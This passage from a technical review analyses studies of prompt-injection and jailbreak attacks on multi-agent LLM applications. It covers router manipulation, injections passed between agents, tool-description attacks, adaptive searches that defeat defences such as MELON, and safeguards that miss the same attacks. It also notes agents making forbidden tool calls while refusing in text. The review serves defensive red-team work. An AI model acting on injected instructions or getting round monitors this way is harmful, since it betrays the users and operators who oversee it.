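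where the two F's are the models' failure rates on the requests for which the module accepts the cheap answer. Suppose the module normally accepts 60% of the cheap model's answers, and on those requests the cheap model fails 5% of the time and the strong one would fail 3% of the time. The cascade then adds 1.2 percentage points of failures. If an attack raises the acceptance rate to 80% and the failure rates to 40% and 10%, it adds 24 points.

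In one experiment, Sun and colleagues prepared an attack on a cascade of open models and used it unchanged on a cascade of commercial models that they could not inspect. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 76%. The strong model still scored 87% on the same altered text, so the cascade itself accounted for much of the loss. Its decision module was right 98.5% of the time before the attack and 73% during it. They also report that their attack produced far more jailbreaks against a cascade than against a strong model alone, though in that test they had full access to the cascade.

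### Defending a router

A defence has to cost much less than the strong model, or routing is pointless. Shafran and colleagues tried a cheap filter that looks for unnatural text. For one router, it caught 97% of the altered questions and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. They then searched for strings that looked more natural, and the filter caught none of them. The new strings redirected fewer questions in some tests, but they still redirected more than half in nearly all tests.

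Sun and colleagues had similar trouble with filters. The strictest setting of one stopped about 79% of attacks but also interfered with 46% of harmless inputs. Zhang and colleagues got much better results with a trained detector, which caught all the existing attacks they tried and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average. But an attacker who knew about the detector could search for text that evades it, as Shafran and colleagues did with their filter.

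*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends that routers rely less on user text and more on facts the application controls, such as the type of task and the customer's account level. The paper also warns that attackers might gradually corrupt a router that learns from its own traffic. OpenAI described GPT-5's router as learning continuously from signals such as users switching models, but this doesn't show that anyone has exploited it.

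Public evidence about commercial routers is limited. Shafran and colleagues ran their tests around the end of 2024. *Route to Rome Attack* (2026) reports that its attack also made commercial routers use expensive models more often, without inside access. Zhang and colleagues repeat a news report that someone got a harmful answer by making GPT-5's router choose a weaker model, but did not test this themselves.

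None of these studies attacked a router that chooses between agents with different permissions, as the shop's does. Relying on such a router for access control would be unwise. Any customer can reach the returns agent by mentioning a return, so the shop has to make that agent safe for every customer.

### When one agent instructs another

In delegation, one agent's output becomes another agent's instructions. When the shop's returns agent requests a £35 refund, the payments agent's model receives the request but not the review that may have prompted it, so it can't determine whether the refund originated with the customer or a reviewer. A filter between the two agents may not help, because the returns agent's model has probably rewritten the hostile instruction as an ordinary business message.

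Lupinacci and colleagues, whose agents installed malware after reading a poisoned document, also tested an attack that passes from one agent to another. They built an application with two agents. The first answered users' questions from a document library and had no command-line access. The second had that access and carried out the first agent's requests. The researchers hid an instruction in a document, the first agent passed the command on, and the second agent ran it.

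They tried six versions of the attack on each of 18 models, up to three times per version, and called a model vulnerable if any attempt worked. Their detailed results also show how many of the 108 combinations of model and version worked:

| How the command arrived | Vulnerable models | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| A retrieved document contained it | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) |
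| A fellow agent passed it on | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Sending the command through another agent helped most against models that otherwise resisted it. Llama 4 never ran the command when it came from a user or a document, but did so in four of the six versions when it came from another agent. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the number rose from one version to four. Some models that ran the command every time for a user, such as GPT-4.1 mini, were slightly less likely to run it for another agent.

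Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people. This may be right, but the experiment changed other things besides the sender. The user's message and the document both surrounded the command with pushy or manipulative language, which could have made a model suspicious. The second agent received the bare command, and its whole job was to carry out other agents' requests. A fairer comparison would send the same bare command to the same agent and change only the stated sender.

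The applications were artificial, with system prompts of only a few sentences, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how often a real product would fail. It is still good evidence that a model that refuses a request in one position may not refuse it in another. A red team can check this by giving the payments agent the same improper request as a customer's message, as retrieved text and as a message from the returns agent.

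The second agent's tools made a large difference. The researchers repeated the test on three models with a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds. Commands from a user or a document still got through, because the model copied them into the tool call, but commands from a fellow agent did not, because the second agent's model picked out the computer's address and dropped the rest. With a file-search tool that can also run other programs, the attack worked again on all three models. A tester who knew only that an agent had "a search tool" could not have predicted this.

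### The pattern of connections

With more than two agents, it also matters which ones can exchange messages. Six agents that can all message each other have 15 links between them, while six in a chain have five, and a message from one end to the other must pass through four intermediaries.

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how the pattern of links between agents affects leaks of private data. They put invented personal details into one agent's memory and had another agent try to extract them over ten rounds of conversation. They tested groups of four to six agents in six patterns, including a chain, a ring, a star and a network with every possible link. More data leaked when there were more links, when the two agents were closer together, and when the agent holding the data was more central. Changing the model altered how much leaked, but these trends mostly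 held.

Testing each agent separately would miss this effect, because the agents are the same in every pattern. Liu and colleagues recommend using few links, keeping sensitive data far from likely attackers, and restricting access through hubs. Counting links isn't enough, because a star has as few links as a chain, but its central agent is one step from all the others, so that agent would be a poor place to keep customer records.

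Most leaks happened in the early rounds, so a short test might find much of the problem. The experiment covered only small networks with invented data, and it started with an attacker already in one agent's position. In the shop, someone would first have to hijack an agent, for instance through a review, so the risk also depends on how hard that is.

*ATLAS* (2026) tested a fuller attack on groups of agents, with 25 harmful objectives in four simulated business settings: financial operations, software development, healthcare and a security team. Its attack program first probes the target's defences, then chooses how to approach the agents. If an agent agrees to a harmful request but doesn't act on it, the program tries to reach the same goal through a different chain of delegation. An attempt counts as successful only if the agents make the harmful tool call.

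Across four models, the program succeeded 85.9% of the time and averaged 5.7 queries per objective. GOAT, the best of three older attack methods, succeeded 82.5% of the time and averaged 10.7 queries. Planning for a group of agents therefore nearly halved the queries but raised the success rate by only 3.4 percentage points. A red team with plenty of time might have found most of the same weaknesses with GOAT.

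The 85.9% also depends heavily on the choice of models. In a separate comparison of ten models, *ATLAS* reports success rates of 62.9% against GPT-4.1 and 38.6% against the less capable GPT-4o mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 99.3% of attacks. A strong model can evidently protect a group of agents well against this attack program, at least in simulated companies, but the result doesn't cover groups with a weaker model in one of the roles.

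The shop can also restrict what its agents can send each other. The returns agent could send the payments agent an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list, and ordinary code could reject anything else. The returns agent would then have no free-text field in which to pass on a reviewer's instructions. The instructions could still lead it to choose the wrong order or reason, so a red team should test whether the code checks those values against the shop's records.

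## Whether a model's test results hold inside an application

Retrieval, tools, routers and delegation can each cause failures that a test of the bare model would miss. Such a test could still help the shop if a model that resists attacks on its own also tends to resist them when it runs the returns agent. To find out, researchers have attacked the same model in different settings, or moved the same attack from one setting to another.

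### One model, alone and inside a sales assistant

Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made the most direct comparison. They attacked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, first alone and then inside a sales assistant for online shops. One of the assistant's six agents talked to the user, one managed report writing, and four were specialists under the manager. Together, the agents could run code, search the web and search a document library. Four ordinary user messages made the assistant call its model 29 times. The researchers recorded the input to each call, which let them add an attack at any of those points.

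The experiment had three stages:

1. They drew 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked plainly. An attacking model then reworded each request over four rounds, using the target's replies. This succeeded for 15 of the 38 requests, or 39.5%.
2. They inserted the 15 successful prompts at each of the 29 points in the assistant's run. The success rate was 13% at the most resistant point and 87% at the least. On average it was 57% when the prompt appeared as a user's message and 40% when it appeared as a tool result.
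3. They took 15 of the 23 requests that had failed in the first stage and attacked again at the 29 points. The attacking model now had five rounds and could read everything in the agent's input. It succeeded 46% of the time at points that involved a tool call and 37% of the time elsewhere.

Wicaksono and colleagues conclude that some weaknesses exist only inside the agent and others only in the model on its own. Their results support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to.

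The 57% success rate in the second stage is higher than the 39.5% in the first, but the researchers had picked those 15 prompts because they worked against the bare model. Their success rate there was 100% by selection, so the assistant appears to have made them less effective. The assistant may not be the cause, though, because a prompt that works once may fail on the next try against the same target. When the researchers sent successful prompts from the third stage again in the same context, the success rate fell by 50% to 80%. They don't report sending the original 15 to the bare model again, so it's unknown how much of the drop in the second stage came from the assistant.

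Each point was tested with only 15 prompts, so the range from 13% to 87% represents two to thirteen successes. If the true rate were 57% everywhere, chance alone would spread 29 such results from roughly 30% to 80%. The actual spread is wider, so the position probably matters, though less than the extremes suggest.

The third stage lacks the same kind of control. Suppose all 38 requests were equally hard and each attack on the bare model had a 39.5% chance of success. A second round of attacks on the 23 failures, still against the bare model, would then succeed at about the same rate, which is close to the rate found inside the assistant. Some requests are surely harder than others, so a real rerun would probably have done worse. But the attacker inside the assistant also had an extra round, more information and 29 places to try. A request with a 5% chance of success at each place would succeed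 in at least one of them 77% of the time.

The study covers one application and one small model. The researchers set the model to low reasoning effort, so it reasoned only briefly before answering. They chose this setting partly because it may weaken a model's defences. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote the attacks and judged the results. It judged whether the output was harmful, not whether a real shop would be harmed, so the rates are weak evidence of whether a sales assistant would misuse its tools.

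### Refusing in words and refusing to act

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models the same harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, both in a plain chat and with tools available. A program checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions, such as changing a record without authorisation. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available.

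A chat test would have been a poor guide to which model was safer with tools. In chat, Llama 3.1 70B refused 76% of the harmful requests and Qwen3 14B refused 75%. With tools, Llama made unsafe calls for 23% of the requests it had refused, and Qwen for 52%. Command R 7B made unsafe calls for the smallest share of the requests it had refused, mainly because it rarely used tools. It used a tool for only 11% of all the harmful requests, and the call was unsafe every time.

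The versions with tools explicitly mentioned those tools, so both the wording and the setting changed. Adding safety reminders to a neutral system prompt cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a separate paper with a similar title, found the same kind of dependence in six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Switching from a system prompt that encouraged tool use to one that stressed safety could change the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. In 219 runs with the safety wording, a model still made a forbidden call and then refused in its final message, so anyone who read only that message would have counted the run as safe.

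The application's developer writes the system prompt, so a published score may come from a model tested under instructions very different from the shop's. Cartagena and Teixeira counted attempted calls, including ones that their own controls blocked, so a shop whose code checks permissions could have the same score but suffer less harm.

### The same attack through a different entrance

An application's design also determines where an attacker can put text. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by testing 13 models in AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. For each pair of a user's task and an attacker's task, they put the same attack text either in a tool's result or in the tool's description. They kept the tasks, the software around the model and the scoring the same.

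The table shows average attack success rates for six of them.

| Model | Attack in tool result | Attack in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

If the shop compared Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-4.1 using attacks in tool results, Gemini would look much safer. Gemini might be the right choice if the main danger were attacks in delivery notes. If the shop worried more about the tool description that the courier company wrote, it would want GPT-4.1.

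Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and 35 of those pairs (44.9%) changed order when the attack moved from tool results to tool descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half, so for these models and this attack, a ranking based on tool results predicted a ranking based on tool descriptions little better than chance.

A changed ranking doesn't always mean a large hidden risk. Sakib and colleagues calculated how much a test of tool results alone would underestimate the higher of each model's two attack success rates. The mean was 9.1 percentage points but the median was 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the total. Without those two, the mean fell to 2.1 points. But a developer who required a success rate of 10% or less for attacks in tool results would have accepted only those two models.

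Some of the difference may arise because an agent reads every tool description but only the results of the tools it calls. If so, the risk to an application would be just as real, but the experiment would be a less direct measure of how much the model trusts each kind of text.

The researchers used only two entrances and one main attack text, and they caution that other texts could give different results. The attacker's goal affected success even more than the combination of model and entrance did. They also ran a small replication outside AgentDojo with four models and simpler tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 were still easier to attack through the same entrance as before, but Llama 3.3 70B switched and became easier to attack through tool descriptions (75%) than through tool results (25%).

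The entrance mattered for defences too. Sakib and colleagues tried three on three models in the simulated bank:

| Defence | Attack in tool result | Attack in tool description | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Mark where outside text begins and ends | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Withhold tools the task doesn't seem to need | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

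Repeating the user's request helped against hostile tool results but not against hostile tool descriptions. Withholding tools stopped both attacks, but the agents then completed fewer than half as many tasks. A developer who tested only attacks through tool results might choose repeating the request as the defence and believe it had reduced the risk everywhere.

### Evidence that results carry over

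The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena gives more support to model tests. Near-copies of one attack worked in about half of its scenarios, which suggests that different applications share some weaknesses. The competition's ranking of models also mostly held when Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on every model. The Claude models remained the most resistant, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest.

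This is consistent with the reversals in Sakib and colleagues' experiment. The Arena's agents did many jobs, but the attacks always arrived in outside content such as emails, files and web pages, never in tool descriptions. A model's ranking may therefore hold across jobs but change when attacks arrive through a different channel.

Other studies agree that some attacks are quite general. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less resistant model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), one injection optimised across many tasks did at least as well as injections optimised for one task each. Injections did not transfer well between model families,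 but that part of the study started from only one small model.

In these studies, attacks transferred between models or between tasks. Transferring an attack to different software can be harder. *INFUSE* took attacks that had succeeded against one coding agent and replayed them in two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of the rest would probably have failed on a second try in the original agent too, but a drop this large suggests that the software around the model matters. Attacks on the models most vulnerable in the first agent didn't consistently transfer best.

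When users ask ordinary questions and there is no attacker, the software around a model often makes little difference to its average safety score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six leading models questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and when to refuse, both directly and inside three kinds of software, and collected 60,112 scored answers. One kind of software let the model use simple tools in a loop, and another called the model a second time to criticise its first answer. Both changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point.

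The third kind split each question into parts, sent them to the model in separate calls and combined the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, mainly because the separate calls usually did not include the multiple-choice options. Gringras found that removing the options alone can change a score by about 5 to 20 points, so much of the apparent loss of safety may come from the test's format.

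The averages also hide differences between models. On the flattery questions, splitting the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average would have been little help in choosing between them.

### Two safeguards that miss the same attacks

Developers often test the parts of an application separately and estimate the safety of the whole from the results. Suppose again that the shop's model and its filter each miss 10% of attacks. Then 1% of attacks get past both if the misses are independent, and 10% do if both miss the same attacks.

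Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If two safeguards examine the same inputs and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and, for two safeguards with equal miss rates, 1 when they always coincide. With miss rates of 10%, the formula becomes

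P(both miss) = 1% + 9% × ρ

Therefore, 5.5% of attacks get past both safeguards when the correlation is 0.5. Out of 10,000 attacks, that is 550 instead of the 100 expected if the safeguards failed independently. Separate tests can measure p₁ and p₂, but finding ρ requires running both safeguards on the same attacks and comparing their misses.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) did this with 560 dangerous actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. The safeguards were a filter with fixed rules and several models acting as judges.

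| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule filter and AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges missed nearly five times as many actions together as they would if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing judges from different companies seemed to help little. The rule filter complemented the judge much better than a second judge did, but only seven actions got past both the filter and the judge, so Yang doesn't claim to have shown that their misses are independent.

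Nobody in this experiment tried to evade the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. Even without an attacker, the filter missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set about cloud computing and related systems, which its rules didn't cover.

Improving one part may not improve the whole either. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the filter's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count that treats referrals to a human as misses. But the new rules caught none of the actions that had got past any combination of three judges. If the shop already had three such judges, it could have reported a better filter without becoming any safer.

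Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an old and weakly protected model, and used an attack program that adapted its prompts to each safeguard separately and to the full set. In every comparison precise enough to tell, attacks succeeded against the full set more often than estimated from the separate tests. The full set also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimate of 60%.

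Safeguards fail together partly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for this, most of the correlation between the weaker safeguards disappeared. That doesn't help the developer, because the same requests still get through. A safeguard's miss rate can also change completely with the type of attack. One filter blocked every prompt of an older type that ends in a string of odd characters, but none written in fluent sentences.

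### What each kind of test can support

A test of the bare model can show that a weakness exists, give a red team attacks to try on the application, and help the shop rule out models that fail easily under many conditions. It can't supply an attack success rate for the finished assistant. A ranking of models is more useful, provided the test used the kinds of entry point and harm that worry the shop. A ranking by refusals in chat is a poor basis for choosing which model gets access to refunds.

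Testers can compromise between testing the bare model and testing the whole application by reproducing the input to the model at one step of an agent's work. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) presents ten of these "threat snapshots". The shop could save the full input to its returns agent, including the system prompt and a hostile review, and send it to several models. This would be an easy way to compare them under the shop's own conditions, but it wouldn't show whether the router had already sent the customer elsewhere, or whether the payments agent would act on a bad answer.

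Testing each safeguard separately helps to locate a fault, but only testing them all together gives the combined miss rate. The shop should let the attackers revise their attempts against all the safeguards together, because a prompt designed to beat either the filter or the model may be easy for the other to stop.

A test of the whole application gives the most relevant rate, but that rate applies only to the version and attacks the testers used. The test copy also has to be realistic. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may recognise that it is being tested and "play along", for instance when testers threaten it in ways no real customer would.

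The shop doesn't need a full new test to learn which entry point is more dangerous for its model. In Sakib and colleagues' experiment, results from three workplaces correctly predicted the more vulnerable entry point in the fourth 76.9% of the time. Results from other developers' models did not help. Trying five pairs of tasks through both entry points, then testing the more vulnerable one, recovered about 73% of the attack success that a test of tool results alone would have missed.

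## How much knowing the design helps an attacker

A red team that knows the shop's assistant reads a tool description from a courier company can test that entry point on the first morning, while an outsider might never think of it. It is harder to say how many more attacks succeed as a result, because experiments that give attackers inside information often give them other advantages too. Three advantages are easy to confuse:

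- facts about the application, such as its tools, its prompts and the safeguards it uses
- the chance to adapt, by trying an attack, watching what happens and revising it
- the model's weights, which let an attacker calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output

An attacker can have any one of these without the others. A former employee of the shop might remember the £50 limit but have no way to test an attack. A customer can test attacks for weeks without learning how the assistant works.

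### Names, tasks and other facts

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether knowing the model's and user's names helps an attacker, using AgentDojo's simulated workplaces and an agent based on GPT-4o. Their attack text addressed the model and pretended to come from the user, and they compared versions with correct names, wrong names and no names. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with attacks that tried to make a banking agent email out its user's personal data.

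| Names in the attack text | Attack success, four workplaces (2024) | Attack success, data leaks from the bank (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

In the 2024 test, knowing both names added 1.9 percentage points, or 12 successes in 629 tests, which could be chance. The gain in the later test was larger, at 4.1 points, and raised a low success rate by about a third. But with only 16 user tasks and four versions of the attack, 4.1 points would be two or three successes.

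Wrong guesses did much more damage in the first test than in the second. In the first, an attacker who was 90% sure of the user's name should have left it out, because the small gain from being right didn't outweigh the risk of losing 22.6 points. In the second, including the name would have helped on average even if the attacker was only 40% sure of it.

Names are a tiny part of a design, though. Knowing where to put the attack text is more valuable, but neither experiment could measure how much it helps, because AgentDojo puts every attacker's text where the agent is sure to read it. A real attacker would have to find out that the shop's assistant reads reviews, and which ones.

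Other details of the design may matter more than names. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attack text worked best near the end of a tool's response, with average success rates of up to 70%. An attacker who knew how the shop's code arranges an order record could tell whether the gift message comes last.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026) compared two attackers that both knew the agent's prompts and tools. One also knew the user's exact task and details of the simulated workplace, such as file names. The other had to write text that would work across many tasks. An attacking model wrote the injections and revised them based on the target's responses. The target in these results was Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

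| Attacking model | Exact task known | Exact task unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |

Knowing the task more than tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but made no difference to the stronger attacker's. The comparison is imperfect because writing one text for many tasks is also harder than writing one for each. Still, it suggests that knowledge of the target can partly make up for a lack of skill, and so a leaked design might help an amateur more than an expert.

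Facts about the application may also become more useful as models improve. Blunt claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B but largely failed on GPT-5. The attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 mostly presented the harmful action as a normal part of the user's task or of the document the agent was reading. Such an attack is hard to write without some idea of what the user is doing and what the documents look like.

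Knowing the design could help an attacker choose more valuable targets as well as succeed more often. A thief who knew the shop's permissions would aim for refunds and could ignore easier attacks that only change the wording of an answer.

### Adapting to the target

The measured effect of adaptation is much larger. In experiments published in January 2025, CAISI tested an agent using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for that model, using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on other tasks that they had kept back for testing.

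This test compared attacks by skilled people who had time to study the target with old attacks that nobody had adapted to it. It doesn't separate the benefit of adapting attacks from the benefit of having experts write them. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three workplaces, so the test didn't measure the value of knowing the application's design either. CAISI suggests that real attackers might therefore succeed without detailed information about their target's environment.

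That may be less true of newer models. The 2026 assessment also developed attacks on tasks from three of the workplaces and tried them in the fourth, the travel agency. They worked almost as well there against Qwen3-4B, but against GPT-5 their success rate fell from about 5% to zero. The rate was already low, and the travel agency was one of the harder workplaces to attack, so the drop is only weak evidence that an attacker needs to know the environment.

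An attacker can benefit from repeated attempts without learning anything from them. In CAISI's experiments, repeating the same attacks raised the success rate from 57% to 80% over 25 tries. An experiment on adaptation should therefore give a fixed attack as many tries as one that changes.

Nasr and colleagues tested an automated search that adapts its attacks based on earlier results. Their program asked a model to write an injection, tried it on the agent, scored the result, and used the best earlier attempts to write new ones. It could make up to 800 queries per test. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's fixed attack on four models without extra defences.

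| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

A tester who used only the fixed attack would have concluded that GPT-5 mini was safe, but the search beat GPT-5 mini in three-quarters of the tests, usually within about 60 queries. Part of this gap comes from the number of attempts, because the search could try hundreds of texts and the fixed attack had only one. These models date from 2024 and 2025. If the shop blocked an account only after a hundred suspicious messages, it would be too late to stop most of these attacks.

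An attacker has to see some of the result to adapt. Someone who hides instructions in a review doesn't normally see what the assistant tells other customers. They could open an account and ask about the kettle themselves, but they would still see only the final reply. The search program had access to more, including the tool calls, so its results are a better guide to what an informed red team could do than to what someone posting a review could do.

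### Knowing the defence

MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, makes it possible to roughly separate the benefit of knowing a defence's design from the benefit of adapting the attack. It runs the agent twice, first on the user's request and then with that request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the tool results probably prompted the call rather than the user, so MELON treats it as an attack. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run.

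With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the success rates were:

- 23% for the fixed attack
- 76% for the adaptive search, without being told about MELON
- 95% for the adaptive search, with full knowledge of how MELON works

Adaptation raised the success rate by 53 percentage points, and knowledge of the defence, MELON, raised it by another 19, cutting the search's failures from 24% to 5%. The informed search was aimed at injections that took effect only in the first run, which the uninformed search had found by luck.

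This is good evidence that knowledge of a defence can help even an attacker who is already adapting. However, it comes from one defence and one model, and the researchers found that results varied a lot between runs of the search. They didn't test an attacker who knew about MELON but had only one try, so the 19 points show how much that knowledge helps someone who can already make hundreds of attempts.

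Another of their experiments suggests that a description of a defence may not be enough to break it. They trained an attacking model against Data Sentinel, a defence that gives a second model a secret word to repeat and treats the incoming text as suspect if it distracts the model from doing so. The attacking model had the method section of the Data Sentinel paper from the start, but its early attempts were simple and failed. After several rounds of feedback, it found a few attacks that partly worked, then improved quickly until it could exploit specific details of the defence.

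Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition for human attackers, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants could see the user's task, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, but they didn't know the models' real names or that there might be a defence. The automated search was also run on 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

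So a large group of people could beat these defences without being told about them. But the results also hint at which design details are worth keeping secret. Spotlighting, a simple defence, marks outside text and tells the model how to treat it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, participants' success rate was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, so their ignorance of it didn't protect the agent. With MELON, their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. Each comparison used only one task, and people may have tried harder on some challenges than others. The pattern still makes sense, because MELON, unlike Spotlighting, depends on a hidden step.

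Some designs also give an attacker little advantage when known. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside text, because attacks would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. An attacker who learned that the shop used such a defence might give up sooner, or look for tasks it doesn't cover. These defences come closest to meeting Kerckhoffs's principle, but they suit a limited range of tasks.

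### Knowing how agents are connected

For an application with several agents, the design includes the links between them. *Agents Under Siege* (Khan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) simulates networks where each link can carry only limited text, messages may arrive out of order, and filters guard some links. The attacker can send text to one agent and wants harmful output from another that outsiders can't reach directly. The attacker knows part of the network's layout, the limits on its links, roughly how likely each filter is to catch an attack, and the type of model the target uses.

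The program used this information to choose routes that could carry the most text with the least risk of detection. It then optimised an attack made of pieces that worked in any order. Against Llama 2 7B, an old open model, this attack succeeded for 72.6% of harmful requests, compared with 1.7% for a standard optimised jailbreak. Against Mistral 7B, the rates were 81.2% and 32.4%.

Much of that difference probably comes from preparing the attack to arrive in pieces and in a random order, rather than from having a map of the network. The standard jailbreak was sent through the network the same way, although it was designed to arrive whole. An attacker could prepare for this after learning only that messages arrive in pieces, without knowing which agent talks to which. Khan and colleagues didn't test an attack that was prepared this way but made without a map.

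The layout of the links between agents affected how often the attack worked: about 78% of the time when every agent was linked to every other, and about 60% in a chain. Liu and colleagues likewise found that private data leaks more easily through densely linked groups. These results show that the design changes the risk, but they don't show whether an attacker needs to know the design. An outsider attacking a densely linked application benefits from the links whether or not they know about them.

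### Watching the agent's steps

An informed tester may have access to the agent's tool calls as well as its design documents. This combines inside access with adaptation, because the tester can see how close a failed attack came to working. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, measured the benefit with a red-teaming program called TrajRed. For each harmful goal, they listed the tool calls that would achieve it and scored each attack by

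progress = steps completed in order ÷ steps on the list

In one example, the attacker wanted the agent to collect the messages from every channel in a Slack workspace and post them on a website. A fixed attack got the agent through the first five of six steps. A tester who saw only the outcome would record a failed attack, just as if the agent had ignored it. The tester would need to see the steps to know that the agent had read the private messages and was one call away from publishing them.

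Zhu and Yang used a model, Qwen3.5-9B, to rewrite six standard attack texts for each task. It knew the user's task, the attacker's goal and the list of tool calls. They trained it in different ways and tested the results on an agent running Qwen3-4B:

| How the attacks were written | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Six standard texts, unchanged | 12.2% |
| Rewritten by the model without training | 28.0% |
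| Rewritten after training on final outcomes | 37.0% |
| Rewritten after training on the agent's steps (TrajRed) | 41.8% |

The jump from 12.2% to 28.0% suggests that facts about the task can help an attacker much more than a pair of names, at least when a capable model uses them. But the rewriting alone may have helped, and nobody tested the same model without the facts. The later gains come from feedback, since the facts stayed the same. Training on outcomes added 9 points, and using the agent's steps added nearly 5 more.

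That last gain depended on how the researchers used the information. They also tested a variant of TrajRed that gave every difference in progress the same weight. This variant pushed agents further along the harmful path than training on outcomes did, but it completed fewer attacks. The full program, which gave larger differences more weight, did better on both measures.

TrajRed also beat AdvAgent, the best of the existing programs in the comparison, by 41.8% to 34.9%. About two-thirds of that lead came from the Slack workplace, which had only 16 test pairs but counted as much as the office, which had 82. In the office and the bank, the lead was less than two points. Seeing the steps therefore seems useful, but how much it helps may vary a lot between applications.

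Zhu and Yang then used the recorded attacks to build a defence, which reduced TrajRed's success rate to zero and hardly affected ordinary tasks. They didn't retrain TrajRed to attack this defence. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, the defence still needs testing against an attacker who knows about it before anyone relies on it.

### Having the model's weights

A company that rents its model can't give testers the weights, but the evidence so far suggests that testers don't need them. The 2026 assessment compared an attack that used the weights with one that could only send queries. Against Qwen3-4B, the versions meant to work across many tasks succeeded 24.1% of the time with the weights and 45.2% without them.

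This can't mean that having the weights makes an attacker weaker, because someone who has them can still send queries. The two attacks also differed in other ways. The one with the weights searched for 30 word fragments to put around a fixed instruction, while the other had GPT-5 write and revise whole passages. A narrower experiment in the same study is a better comparison because it changed only one thing, replacing the calculated changes in the attack that used the weights with random ones. The random version did about as well, succeeding roughly 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the original.

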